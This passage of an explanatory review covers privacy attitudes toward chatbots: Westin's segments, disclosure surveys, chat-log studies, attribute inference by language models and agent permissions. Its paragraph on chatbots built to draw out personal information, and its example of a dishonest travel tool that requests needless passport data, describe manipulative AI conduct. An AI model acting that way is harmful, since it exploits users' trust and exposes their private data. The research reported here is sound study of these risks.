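| Google's online survey tool, 2014 | 38% | 57% | 6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2014 | 49% | 40% | 10% |

Westin's groups still appear in arguments about privacy law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, used them in *Privacy Fundamentalists Don't Care About the Privacy Preferences of the Silent Majority* (2020) to argue that loud fundamentalists drown out a "silent majority" of pragmatists and unconcerned people, about three in four Americans. Westin's 2003 figures for those two groups add up to 74%, but his scoring creates much of that majority. His three statements, each with two possible verdicts, give eight patterns of answers, and six of them make someone a pragmatist. If everybody answered by tossing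 a coin, about 75% would be pragmatists. None of the statements is about weighing benefits against risks, so a pragmatist on this scale is someone with mixed opinions of companies and the law.

Some people who share everything would also count as privacy fundamentalists. A person who thinks that companies do as they like and the law is no help may well decide there is no point in holding anything back.

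The 1998 survey of web users by Cranor and colleagues led to a grouping that is closer to what people disclose. In a companion paper, *Privacy in E-Commerce* (1999), Ackerman, Cranor and Reagle sorted the respondents into fundamentalists (17%), a pragmatic majority (56%) and the marginally concerned (27%). The fundamentalists were generally unwilling to give websites any data, even those that offered privacy protections, which is close to blanket refusal. The marginally concerned would provide data under almost any conditions, though they often expressed mild worry.

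### How well the groups predict choices

Woodruff and colleagues tested whether Westin's groups predict what people would do. Their 884 US participants responded to his three statements and, at least a week later, each considered three of 20 situations. In one, a marketing company offers a person $1,000 and free genetic testing in return for the rights to all their present and future medical records. Participants rated how likely they would be to accept on a scale from 1 to 5.

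After allowing for the number of tests, the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in any of the 20 situations. If fundamentalists were blanket refusers, they should have given much lower ratings than everyone else. They gave just over half of the most unwilling answers and just over half of the most willing ones.

On average, knowing someone's group explained 2% of the variation in their answers. Even that overstates how much the groups explain, because with about 128 people rating each situation, three groups unrelated to the answers would still appear to explain about 1.6% by chance.

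The researchers then told participants what would happen if they shared. For example, the medical records might help cure a disease that nobody in the participant's family had. Across 74 such outcomes, the groups still gave similar answers, so fundamentalists did not react more strongly to particular consequences. The situations were hypothetical. Only about 13 unconcerned people rated each one, so the study could have missed modest differences involving that group.

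Chris Jay Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban, both at Berkeley, criticised the pragmatist category for a different reason, arguing that many pragmatists know too little about the rules and companies' practices to weigh anything properly. US privacy policy expects rational consumers to read companies' privacy policies and choose services that suit them. In their 2014 article *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus*, Hoofnagle and Urban question whether such consumers exist (abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin's Privacy Classifications of Consumers*).

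Chatbot users have the same problem. Only 24% of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed had read the privacy policy of a chatbot they used. Some misunderstood opting out of model training, and about 43% wrongly expected that deleting their chats would erase, within days, what the model had learned from them. Someone who believes this may share too much even after weighing every item carefully.

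### Counting refusers among chatbot users

Answers about particular kinds of data give a firmer estimate of how many people refuse everything. Blanket refusers refuse every kind of data, so their share can't be larger than the share who refuse the kind people mind sharing least. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, that was personality and interests, which 5.7% of the 211 participants were "not at all willing" to share. At most 12 participants were therefore blanket refusers, and there may have been none, since those 12 could have been willing to share something else. Allowing for the size of the sample, the true upper limit for people like these is between about 3% and 10%.

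The same reasoning limits how many people would share everything. No participant was "very willing" to share banking details or photos, so nobody was very willing to share all 12 kinds of data. Fourteen people were at least slightly willing to share banking details, so at most 14 were at least slightly willing to share everything. Subtracting everyone who might have refused everything or shared everything leaves at least 185 people, or 88% of the sample, who would share some kinds of data but not others.

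The maximum share of blanket refusers is higher among the web users surveyed in 1998. Of these, 82% were always or usually comfortable naming their favourite television show, so at most 18% could have lacked that comfort for every item on the list. That is close to the 17% whom Ackerman, Cranor and Reagle called fundamentalists.

The US survey by Gumusel and colleagues gives a rough minimum for blanket refusal. Eight of its 267 chatbot users (3.0%) wrote in that they would not be comfortable sharing any data with a chatbot. The question did not list this as an option, so others may have felt the same without saying so. The true figure for either population could fall outside the range of 3.0% to 5.7%, but both surveys suggest that few users refuse everything. Counting everyone who was very uncomfortable sharing "personal information" in general would have given 40%.

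People who share some items and refuse others may be weighing each item, or they may have a fixed list of things they never share, such as bank details or photos, however useful they would be. The survey by Malki and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because it never varied how relevant the data was.

The experiment by Grande and colleagues comes closer to separating blanket refusal from item-by-item weighing, because it varied who would use the data and why. The 9.5% who refused every scenario may be blanket refusers, but a person who would never give her medical records to a drug company might still ask a chatbot about a headache.

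### People who stay away

All of these chatbot surveys miss people who refuse to share anything with a chatbot in the simplest way, by not using one. The UK survey covered only regular users, so it also missed people who had tried a chatbot and given up over privacy. There could be many of them. When Zufferey and colleagues asked users what would make them stop, 53% of the 258 who answered named privacy risks, such as a data leak.

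Zufferey and colleagues also surveyed 121 people who didn't use chatbots. These non-users were more worried than users about a chatbot company having any of the five kinds of lifestyle and health data. Three quarters of them were at least moderately worried about their physical health data, compared with fewer than half of users. The gap was smaller or absent for other data. About 60% of non-users were not worried at all about data on their religion, almost the same as among people who used only online chatbots. The gap also shrank when the questions became concrete. For example, one in five people in each group would have been very or extremely comfortable giving a chatbot a list of their votes.

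Few of the non-users said that privacy was what kept them away. Of the 103 who gave a reason:

- 65% had no need for a chatbot or no opportunity to use one
- 10% did not trust chatbots
- 8% did not know how to use them
- 7% preferred human contact
- 6% had ethical objections
- 4% were afraid, including the American whose remark "AI is from the devil" became the paper's title

The 10% who lacked trust include people who doubted the chatbots' answers, so the share who avoided chatbots to protect their data may be below 10%. Even with everyone who was afraid or had ethical objections, the total is only a fifth.

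However, some people who say they have "no need" for a chatbot may also be refusing to share data with one. A chatbot is less useful to someone who would never tell it anything personal, so that person might truthfully say they don't need one. The non-users also had Prolific accounts and had agreed to answer questions about themselves, so the sample would have missed people who avoid giving data to any website. Blanket refusers are therefore probably more common in the whole population than among chatbot users, but nobody has measured their share well.

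### Newer ways of sorting people

Researchers have kept looking for privacy types, often because an app could offer each type suitable default settings. Romare, Karegar and Fischer-Hübner (2025), in *Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs*, studied services that connect devices so that one event triggers another, such as locking the front door when the owner's phone leaves the house. They showed 301 people in Europe and the US four of these automations and the risk each one carried. For example, someone who intercepted the phone's location could predict when the house would be empty.

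The researchers then used a clustering program to group participants with similar answers about how much they worried about control and confidentiality and how much they wanted to know about the use of their data. They called the groups Basic (16%), Medium (65%) and High (19%). They also asked 36 yes-or-no questions about sharing particular data with particular recipients for particular purposes. Even the Basic group, the least worried, accepted on average no more than about 35% of the sharing for any one kind of data, purpose or recipient. Participants had just read about the risks, which probably made them all more cautious.

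These groups look much like Westin's, with a large middle and two small ends, but a clustering program will produce groups whether or not distinct types of people exist. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1 with values near zero indicating overlap, two groups scored 0.31 and three scored 0.21. Romare and colleagues chose three partly because two would have given designers too little variety. The labels therefore divide a continuous range of worry at convenient points, and the 19% in the High group isn't a count of people who refuse everything.

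In *Taste for Privacy*, Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) varied the recipient instead, asking 782 University of Vermont students how comfortable they were sharing identifying data with 17 kinds of recipient. The students were most comfortable with friends, medical professionals and relatives, and least comfortable with strangers and with companies whose customers they were not. The researchers conclude that privacy preferences depend on the relationship between a person and a recipient, and should not be treated as a "blanket" property of the person.

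Refusing to tell chatbots anything can therefore be part of deciding separately for each recipient what to share. The eight people who would tell a chatbot nothing may still tell their doctors everything. Past experience also affects whom people are willing to share with. Students who had been through more kinds of childhood adversity, such as abuse or neglect, were less comfortable sharing data with relatives, the police and employers, but their comfort with friends and strangers was no different.

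Some students in the study were more comfortable than others with most recipients, so general tendencies may still matter. The study was also unlikely to attract blanket refusers, because all participants had agreed to wear a ring that monitored their bodies.

Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, studied what people wrote without a researcher prompting them. They collected about 2.5 million posts from the largest Reddit forum about ChatGPT and trained software to find those about security or privacy, which came to 30,240, or 1.2%. Two of the researchers then read 440 of these closely and described four attitudes:

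- *Cautious* users remove personal details from prompts, turn off model training or run a chatbot on their own computer.
- *Inquisitive* users ask others, or the chatbot itself, what happens to their data.
- *Privacy-dismissive* users put the benefits first and often mock other people's worries. One wrote, "Who cares if they have your data?"
- *Resigned* users dislike the collection of their data but think they can't prevent it.

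Ali and colleagues don't say how common each attitude is. The 440 posts came from 433 people, so almost everyone appears only once, and one post isn't enough to tell whether its writer treats all personal data alike. Someone who mocks worries about advertising, for example, may never have typed in a bank card number. Users' worries also changed with the news. Posts about data collection and security increased in March 2023, after a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats, but people didn't necessarily share less.

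### Sharing out of resignation

Resigned users can look like people who don't care. In Malki and colleagues' UK survey, one participant justified sharing by saying their data was already "all over the Internet". Another thought that people who avoided the app were "still hoovered up as a data point". A Reddit user wrote, "If I want the latest tech, I have to sell my soul/privacy."

The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this *digital resignation*. In their account, as summarised by Lovato and colleagues, people want to control their information but feel unable to, and companies encourage that feeling by obscuring what they do with jargon and misleading names. Lovato and colleagues see the same pattern in their students, who used social media heavily despite being uncomfortable sharing data with the platforms.

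The privacy calculus can show why resignation and indifference lead to the same behaviour. What matters to a resigned person is how much extra harm one more disclosure would cause, which is

*p* × (1 − *q*) × *H*

where *q* is the probability that outsiders will get the same information some other way. Take the woman who wanted to ask an app about her depression in a prompt that identified her. Her expected harm was 10, more than the 9 that the answer was worth, so she kept quiet. If she comes to believe there is a 95% chance that the information will get out anyway, the extra harm falls to 0.5 and she asks. A person who would hardly mind a leak, with a harm of 5, asks too. A researcher who saw only their chats could not tell them apart.

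If *q* fell, for example because a new law forced other companies to delete what they held, the resigned person would go back to keeping quiet, while the indifferent person would keep sharing. A survey could test for resignation by asking people what they would share if they were sure that nobody else had the information.

The formula also shows why resignation is a mistake, because *q* differs from item to item. Someone whose phone number has leaked several times loses little by typing it again, but if she has told nobody about her depression, its *q* is close to zero. Treating everything as lost makes her careless with the few things that are still private.

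Distrust doesn't always lead to resignation. Fourteen of Malki and colleagues' participants expressed cynicism or distrust towards AI companies, and for some it was a reason to be careful. One described users as "our own first line of defence". Even resigned people don't seem to share everything, since nobody in that survey was fully open.

The number of resigned users is harder to estimate. In a survey by Zufferey and colleagues, many of the people who said they would stop using chatbots over privacy named things that already happen, such as the company storing their personal data. They may not have known this, as Zufferey and colleagues suggest, or they may have known and felt that stopping would change nothing. In the same survey, 14% said nothing would make them stop, but some of them could be contented rather than resigned.

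### When a fixed rule works better

The main argument for weighing each item is that refusing to share has drawbacks too. *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States*, from the Niskanen Center, another US think tank, argues that more privacy is not always better if people have to give up something else they value. ITIF's examples are small trades, such as joining a supermarket loyalty scheme for a discount. The stakes can be higher with AI apps. Few people would misuse the fact that someone has a nut allergy, but a blanket refuser who doesn't mention it to the diet app may get a week of meals that puts them in hospital.

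The usual objection is that nobody can estimate the probability of harm. But a user doesn't need an exact figure, only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Sharing pays when *B* > *p* × *H*, so the threshold is

*p* = *B* ÷ *H*

For the diet app's user, sharing her weight has a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 100, so she should share it unless the chance of harm is above 10%. She can be fairly confident that the chance is lower than that without knowing much about the company. Sharing her phone number has a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 300, so she would have to be sure that the chance of harm was below one in 300. She couldn't be sure of that from any privacy policy, so refusing is sensible.

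A fixed rule therefore works well for data with a low threshold, such as bank details and phone numbers, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and rarely improve an answer. The user loses almost no benefit by following the rule, and it saves effort. Romare and colleagues point out that detailed privacy controls can overwhelm people, and that having many options can leave them less satisfied with their choices. If just considering a request takes the diet app's user 1 unit of effort, a text reminder worth 1 isn't worth thinking about.

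A rule made in advance also helps people whose judgement slips during a conversation. Two of Malki and colleagues' participants said that human-like chats had caught them off guard. Someone who has already decided never to give her address doesn't have to judge, during a sympathetic exchange, whether to make an exception.

Extending the rule to all personal data is much harder to defend as a way of avoiding harm, because it means withholding the allergy, which is useful for the meal plan, along with the phone number. Some people may have other reasons for refusing, such as objecting to the companies themselves, as some of the non-users did. A better meal plan would not address that objection.

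Weighing can also lead to near-total refusal when someone has a great deal to lose. Suppose a woman hiding from a violent ex-partner wants advice on renting a flat. Naming her town would improve the answer by an amount she values at 10 units, but she puts the harm of being found at 10,000. She should name it only if the chance that he finds her as a result is below one in a thousand, and she can't be that sure of any company. By the same calculation, she should also withhold her job, her children's ages and most other facts about her life.

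## What users disclose in practice and what can be inferred from it

Deciding whether to share something takes attention, and people using a chatbot are usually focused on something else, such as finishing an email. Survey respondents are probably at their most careful because they are being asked about privacy directly. The limits they report are much harder to find when researchers watch people work. Even when someone does hold something back, the facts she shares freely may reveal it.

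### Ten students and a warning panel

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computing students at a US university use an imitation of ChatGPT running on an OpenAI model. Each student thought aloud during two video-call sessions, where the tasks included summarising emails, searching a housing contract and drafting messages. The researchers had planted personal details in these materials, including names, home addresses and social security numbers, and encouraged the students to treat them as real or as their own. They did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

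In the first session, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about the sensitive details and sent the chatbot most of them. One left out some email headers but stopped doing so by the later tasks. The tenth asked the chatbot only to explain a few terms, so he shared nothing. Nobody disguised a detail, and nobody looked for the settings that control model training and memory.

In the second session, a panel appeared beside the chat whenever a student tried to send a name, email address, phone number, home address, social security number or date of birth. It listed each item and offered to redact it, replace it with a fake or, for addresses and birth dates, make it less exact. Students could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged. Three students anonymised every flagged item, five anonymised some and sent others, and one sent everything. The tenth student again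 barely used the chatbot, and sent the flagged details in two emails unchanged.

The students had limits on what they would share, but most needed a reminder before they acted on them. When the panel flagged a social security number, one student said, "I do not want my SSN going anywhere." A few days earlier, he had been one of the eight who showed no such concern. Four students also began deleting details by hand after seeing the panel at least once.

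Eight students said they chose what to share based on what the task required. One kept the names in a set of emails because the summaries would make no sense without them. Another, searching a car lease, reread the task, decided that dates of birth didn't matter and removed them. But some students gave up on anonymising an item if they thought doing so might make the answer even slightly worse.

Four students mentioned how sensitive an item was, but they disagreed about home addresses. One did not see an address as a serious privacy concern, while another had not realised that addresses and birth dates mattered until the panel listed them. Four considered whose data it was, and also disagreed. One guarded her own details more than other people's and admitted that this was "not good". Another sent his own because they were "just my details". Three talked about effort, including a student who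 said he wouldn't normally anonymise anything but found clicking a button easy.

By design, the panel did not flag health or financial details, to test whether students would look for those themselves, and only one did. Four others noticed unflagged details, such as a bank account number or an insurance ID, or realised that there might be more, but left them in. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 93% of people refused outright to share banking details. The students may have cared less because the account wasn't really theirs, but they may also have assumed that anything the panel didn't flag was safe.

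A study of ten computing students from one university can't show how common any of this is. Every student also saw the panel in the second session, so practice or guessing the study's purpose may have contributed to the change. But the change was large, from no students using any of the panel's techniques in the first session to eight of the ten in the second.

The panel also pointed students to two of ChatGPT's privacy settings, and five students used at least one. One student said she would opt out of model training, but stayed in after reading the description, which stresses the benefits of staying in. Another opted out, turned off the chatbot's memory and then stopped anonymising anything, because he trusted the company to keep its word.

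Few users do much to protect themselves. The people Malki and colleagues surveyed had taken an average of 1.4 of the eight protective steps on the researchers' list. The most common were deleting chat history (31.3%) and removing sensitive information from prompts (27.0%). The second figure probably understates people's care, because someone who never types anything sensitive has nothing to remove. Opting out of model training is a better test of care, since it would suit almost anyone who objects to the practice, and only 15 people (7.1%) had done it. This is largely because only 61 people (28.9%) knew the option existed, but at least 46 of those 61 had not used it. Some may have felt resigned, and many probably didn't mind, since about three quarters of participants were at most slightly concerned about training.

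### What chat logs contain

Chat logs record what people type when nobody is asking them about privacy. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examines WildChat, a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In a sample of the English conversations, detection software found identifying information in more than 70% of users' queries.

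Most of the detected items behind that figure were names of people and organisations, and many of the people may have been characters, because WildChat users often asked for stories. The collection's curators had already removed some identifying data, which may be one reason email and home addresses were rare. The service also required no account, so it may have attracted people with something to hide. Mireshghallah and colleagues separately found sensitive topics that the software is not built to catch, such as drug use and sexual preferences, in almost 15% of conversations. They also found identifying data in unexpected places, including nearly half of translation requests. Someone translating a letter is thinking about the language and pastes in the names and addresses with the rest of the text.

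More recent studies use people's complete ChatGPT histories. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate theirs, which contained 1.24 million messages in all. A language model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information and sorted those into 20 kinds. The table shows some of these kinds, and its last column, calculated from the other figures, gives each as a share of all messages.

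| Kind of data | Share of messages with personal information | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mood and personality | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Location | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Religion | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 0.6% |
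| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The top and bottom of the table broadly match what people say in surveys. Users often discuss work and daily habits, and rarely type identifiers or passwords. Sexual orientation ranks last, presumably because it seldom comes up.

The 0.6% of messages that contained credentials still amounts to about 8,000 messages from little more than a thousand people. In the survey by Zufferey and colleagues, 92% of people who used only online chatbots had never shared credentials. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless a few people sent most of the messages. Programmers are a likely source. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that most of the strings their software flagged as bank account numbers were access keys for online services.

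The table probably understates how often people give identifiers, because each message counts under only one heading. A CV with a phone number might count only as "job and education". The figures also depend on how a language model classified the messages and on who was willing to sell their chat histories to researchers.

How often people disclosed personal information did not change noticeably with experience. On average, 52% of a person's messages with personal information came in the first half of their history.

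Other counts differ because researchers define personal data differently. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of ChatGPT histories, 22% of conversation turns and 35% of conversations contained personal data. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), about 21% of 179,057 conversations contained personal health information. That share is far higher than those in the physical and mental health rows above, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because a conversation has more chances to qualify than a single message and this count included diets, workouts and sleep tracking. The share of conversations that the researchers rated as high or extreme risk was much smaller, at most 4.5% in any age group.

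### How conversation loosens limits

A chatbot's replies can make people less watchful about their privacy. Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* describes an experiment in which 216 people signed up for a simulated fitness app. The researchers randomly varied how much the app's messages built on the user's earlier answers and how much the user could click on and zoom into. People found the more interactive versions more playful and worried less about their privacy.

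A real back-and-forth distracted people, though the researchers had expected it to make them more alert. Participants rated their worry on a questionnaire, and the university's account doesn't say whether they gave the app more data. The researchers suggest interrupting a chat now and then, such as with a pop-up feedback request, to give users a moment to think. The warning panel in the student study was a similar interruption, and it also told students what to think about.

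Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, measured disclosure itself by randomly assigning 502 people to talk either to an ordinary chatbot or to one of several they had built to draw out personal information. People revealed very little to the ordinary chatbot. More than 90% of those who talked to the chatbots built to draw out information disclosed personal data, and over 80% responded to every request for it. When the researchers instead offered people an optional form in exchange for a more personal chat, 24% gave any data and 6% answered everything.

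Participants remained somewhat guarded. They most often gave their age, hobbies and country, which are mostly general data, and less often their health conditions or income, though the chatbots may also have asked about those less. Many noticed when a chatbot asked for more, rated it as riskier and gave it false details. But participants trusted one of the chatbots as much as the ordinary one, even though it got considerably more personal information out of them, so a person's sense that something is wrong is an unreliable safeguard. Participants knew they were in a university study, which may have made them more forthcoming than they would be with an unknown app.

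Some people also relax their limits on sharing without any pressure from the app. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, people disclosed personal data in more than 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. The researchers did not assign these roles, so people who already wanted to talk about themselves may have chosen to treat it as a companion.

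### How harmless facts identify a person

A student in the panel study copied an insurance document starting just below the name. "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine," he said. Many chatbot users seem to share this assumption, but it can be badly wrong.

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released state employees' hospital records without names but with postcodes, birth dates and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor lived. Six people on it shared his birth date, three of those were men, and only one lived in his postcode area, so she could identify his medical records even though his name had been removed.

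In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney estimated from census figures that 87% of Americans could be singled out by their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Philippe Golle redid the calculation with newer census data in 2006 and got 63%.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose people's ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are then 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. If *n* people live in a postcode area and *k* is the number of combinations, the chance that nobody else there shares a given person's combination is about

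*e*^(−(*n* − 1) ÷ *k*)

where *e* is about 2.718. In an area of 8,000 people this comes to 87%, and in one of 25,000 people to 65%. The answer depends heavily on the size of the area, and American postcode areas vary from a few people to tens of thousands. A full British postcode usually covers only a street or part of one, so there a birth date alone would nearly always be enough.

Giving less detail makes a person much harder to identify. If a woman in the area of 8,000 gives her year of birth instead of the full date, there are only 160 combinations of sex and birth year, and about 50 people share hers. But people rarely share only three facts in a chat. If she also mentions that she is a vet, she may well be the only 42-year-old female vet in the area. She has not typed her name, phone number or address, and surveys suggest that most people would happily share each of the facts she did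 give.

Even when only one person fits a description, identifying her takes a list that links the description to a name, as the voter list did for the governor, and such lists have gaps. A vet is easy to find because her practice probably has a website, while a warehouse worker may not appear on any public list. So the chance of someone identifying a user who hasn't given her name (*r* in the earlier calculations) depends on her job and town as well as on what she types, and she will find it hard to estimate.

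Before sharing a new fact, someone who wants to stay anonymous has to consider how many people would still fit that fact and everything she has already said, rather than judge the fact on its own.

### What a language model can guess

Sweeney matched facts that people had stated, but a language model can also guess unstated facts from a person's topics and way of writing. Zaman and Garimella tested this on 1,057 of their donors. They removed every message in which Meta's Llama 3.3 detected a direct statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

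| Fact | Model's guess right | Right if it always gave the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age group (four options) | 52% | 40% |

These percentages are calculated from the results for each group. The model was good at identifying people's country, but the researchers' filter for place names worked only on English messages, and the rest of the filtering did not target where people lived. Brazilians writing in Portuguese were also easy to identify. For gender and age, the model did only 10 to 12 percentage points better than giving the same answer every time.

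The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to guess that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A female engineer in Lagos is therefore harder to profile correctly, but wrong guesses can also hurt her if a company uses them to decide which job advertisements to show her.

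Most people would tell a chatbot their country, gender and age, but mental health is a more worrying subject. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, 2026) examined what a single conversation about it can reveal. They simulated the conversations because real ones come without a list of true facts to check guesses against. Anthropic's Claude played each of 240 people, based on their profiles from a US health survey, in a chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers told Claude to treat personal information as private and stay vague about anything too sensitive. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the person.

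The table shows how often the model found enough evidence to guess a fact and how often its first guess was right. The last column covers real counselling transcripts and shows only how often the model made a guess, because there were no profiles to check the guesses against.

| Fact | Guessed, simulated chats | First guess right | Guessed, real counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 94.9% | 57.5% |
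| Whether in counselling now | 94.2% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| Age | 47.1% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Occupation | 45.0% | 64.8% | 25.9% |
| Marital status | 44.6% | 93.5% | 56.1% |
| Education | 27.9% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Region of the country | 0.4% | 100% (one case) | 12.3% |

On average, the model worked out about seven of the 21 facts on its first guess. A conversation about someone's mental health predictably reveals their condition, but the incidental facts matter more because they can identify the person. With three guesses per fact, the model got 15 right for one simulated person, a 43-year-old married mother with a master's degree who worked in a hospital and had anxiety and depression. The list did not include where she lived, and she would be hard to find without that. A real user who had asked the same chatbot for a local plumber would have revealed their location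 too.

Simulated and real conversations contained almost the same number of facts, about nine each, but the simulated people talked more about symptoms and revealed less about who they were. Real users may therefore be easier to identify than the simulation suggests, at least if they talk to chatbots as they talk to counsellors. It is also unclear how well a model told to be discreet simulates a discreet person. Claude was given the whole profile and may have dropped hints that a real person would have avoided.

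Wang and colleagues found almost no link between how distressed the simulated people were and how much the model could work out about them. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, so keeping a chat brief gives little protection.

### When people see the guesses

People may be more careful once they know what a model can infer. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested this with 465 US smartphone owners. Participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to their calendar, contacts, photos and location. They then installed the researchers' app, which sent some of this data, including only ten photos, to language models on a university computer. The app showed each person five guesses about themselves.

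Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. The most common subjects were where people lived or went (24.7%) and their finances (17.4%), and 8.5% were about medical conditions. One correct guess named a person's ADHD medication. Some guesses were about other people, such as a child's genetic condition, so a user who grants access to her phone can also expose information about people who never agreed to share it.

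Afterwards, participants were less comfortable sharing each of the four kinds of data. Comfort fell least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. It fell most for photos, which makes sense if people think of a photo as only a picture. The overall drop also supports Zufferey and colleagues' view that people need a concrete example to picture a privacy risk.

People were comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some disliked the possible consequences of an error, such as a burglar believing they were rich. When an accurate guess made people uncomfortable, they usually said the subject was private. Comfort with sharing fell most among people who received guesses that were both accurate and unwelcome.

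In an optional question at the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, 28% said they would not, and 13 people said they would now be more comfortable sharing. About a quarter of those who would not change said they were already careful. These answers may exaggerate the effect, because participants could easily tell what the researchers hoped to hear, and the study had no comparison group that used the app without seeing any guesses. About half of the eligible people never agreed to take part, and they may have been the most cautious. The researchers also did not check whether anyone later changed their phone's permissions.

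## Standing permissions for memory, connected accounts and agents

A *standing permission* is one approval that covers many later disclosures. For example, once a phone owner lets an app see her photos, the app can look at every photo she takes. AI apps increasingly depend on these permissions. *Memory* lets a chatbot keep facts from one conversation and use them in another. A *connected account* lets it read the user's email, calendar or files. An *agent*, an AI app that carries out a task in several steps, may use both, and can also send messages or spend money on the user's behalf.

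### One approval for a whole bundle

A standing permission offers the user a bundle to take or leave. In the privacy calculus, she should take it when

*B*₁ + *B*₂ + … > *p*₁ × *H*₁ + *p*₂ × *H*₂ + …

where each number stands for one item in the bundle.

Suppose an agent wants to read a woman's calendar to find dates for a holiday. In invented units, sharing her free days has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 1. The calendar also shows a therapy appointment, with an expected harm of 4, and a job interview, with an expected harm of 3, neither of which helps with the holiday. If she could choose, she would share only the free days, for a net benefit of 9. If she can only share the whole calendar, the benefit is still 10 but the expected harm is 8. Weighed correctly, she should still connect it, even though this discloses two entries she would have refused to type.

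When someone connects her calendar to an AI app, she has to weigh the sensitivity and usefulness of entries that don't exist yet. If she approves access in January and gets a hospital appointment in March, her approval covers the appointment and the app doesn't ask her again. She can disconnect the calendar, but only if she remembers that she connected it.

Asking her about every item would let her choose again, but it takes effort. Wu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) that an agent often needs several pieces of data for one request, and that people tire of prompts. If each prompt takes 1 unit of effort, as assumed earlier for the diet app, a task with a dozen items takes 12, which is more than the free days were worth to her.

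### Booking a trip

Suppose she asks the agent to book four days in Lisbon for herself and her young daughter. The table lists what each step needs and what else the agent can reach once she approves the source. The details are invented.

| Step | What the step needs | Source | What else the approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose dates | Free days in the school holidays | Calendar | Therapy, job interviews, other people's plans |
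| Apply her preferences | Nut allergy, aisle seat | Memory | Whatever the app kept from earlier chats |
| Search flights and hotels | Home city, dates, budget | Travel sites | Later searches on the same sites |
| Enter the passengers | Names, birth dates, passport numbers | Cloud drive | Every other document stored there |
| Pay | Card number, billing address | Saved payment details | Other purchases |
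| Confirm | Booking references | Email | The whole inbox, including what others wrote |

In the flight booking that Wu and colleagues describe, the agent takes the dates and places from the request and the passenger's name and birth date from memory. It may ask only for the payment card, so the user may not notice the other steps. Someone who would hesitate to type a passport number into a web form might never see the agent use it.

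The agent can also send more than the booking requires. In the researchers' example, a faulty or dishonest travel tool asks for passport numbers for a domestic flight. Even an honest tool may ask for "relevant" user data so vaguely that the language model sends too much. Some of the data belong to the daughter, who hasn't agreed to share them.

### Always, once or never

Wu and colleagues asked 203 US adults to train an imaginary personal assistant on a website built for the study. Participants first answered questions about privacy, which the researchers expected to make them more careful. They then worked through 20 requests to the assistant, each needing one or more outside tools, such as a banking service or a fitness tracker. For each kind of data listed for a tool, they chose to always share it, share it but be asked again next time, refuse but be asked again next time, or never share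 it. In five of the requests, the list included data the tool did not need, and the site warned participants that this could happen.

| Area | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
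| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% |

People were willing to make standing rules, but they mostly wanted to decide each time. More than half of the answers were one of the two options that ended with "ask me next time".

Health and fitness came second for "always share", ahead of shopping and work, probably because each request had an obvious use for the data, such as booking a hospital appointment.

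Few participants had one rule for everything. About 83% chose "always share" at least once and 68% chose "never share" at least once, so at least half did both. But many had one rule for a whole area. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and the same was true of smart-home devices. Only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel, so a person can have one rule for entertainment and still decide case by case about finance.

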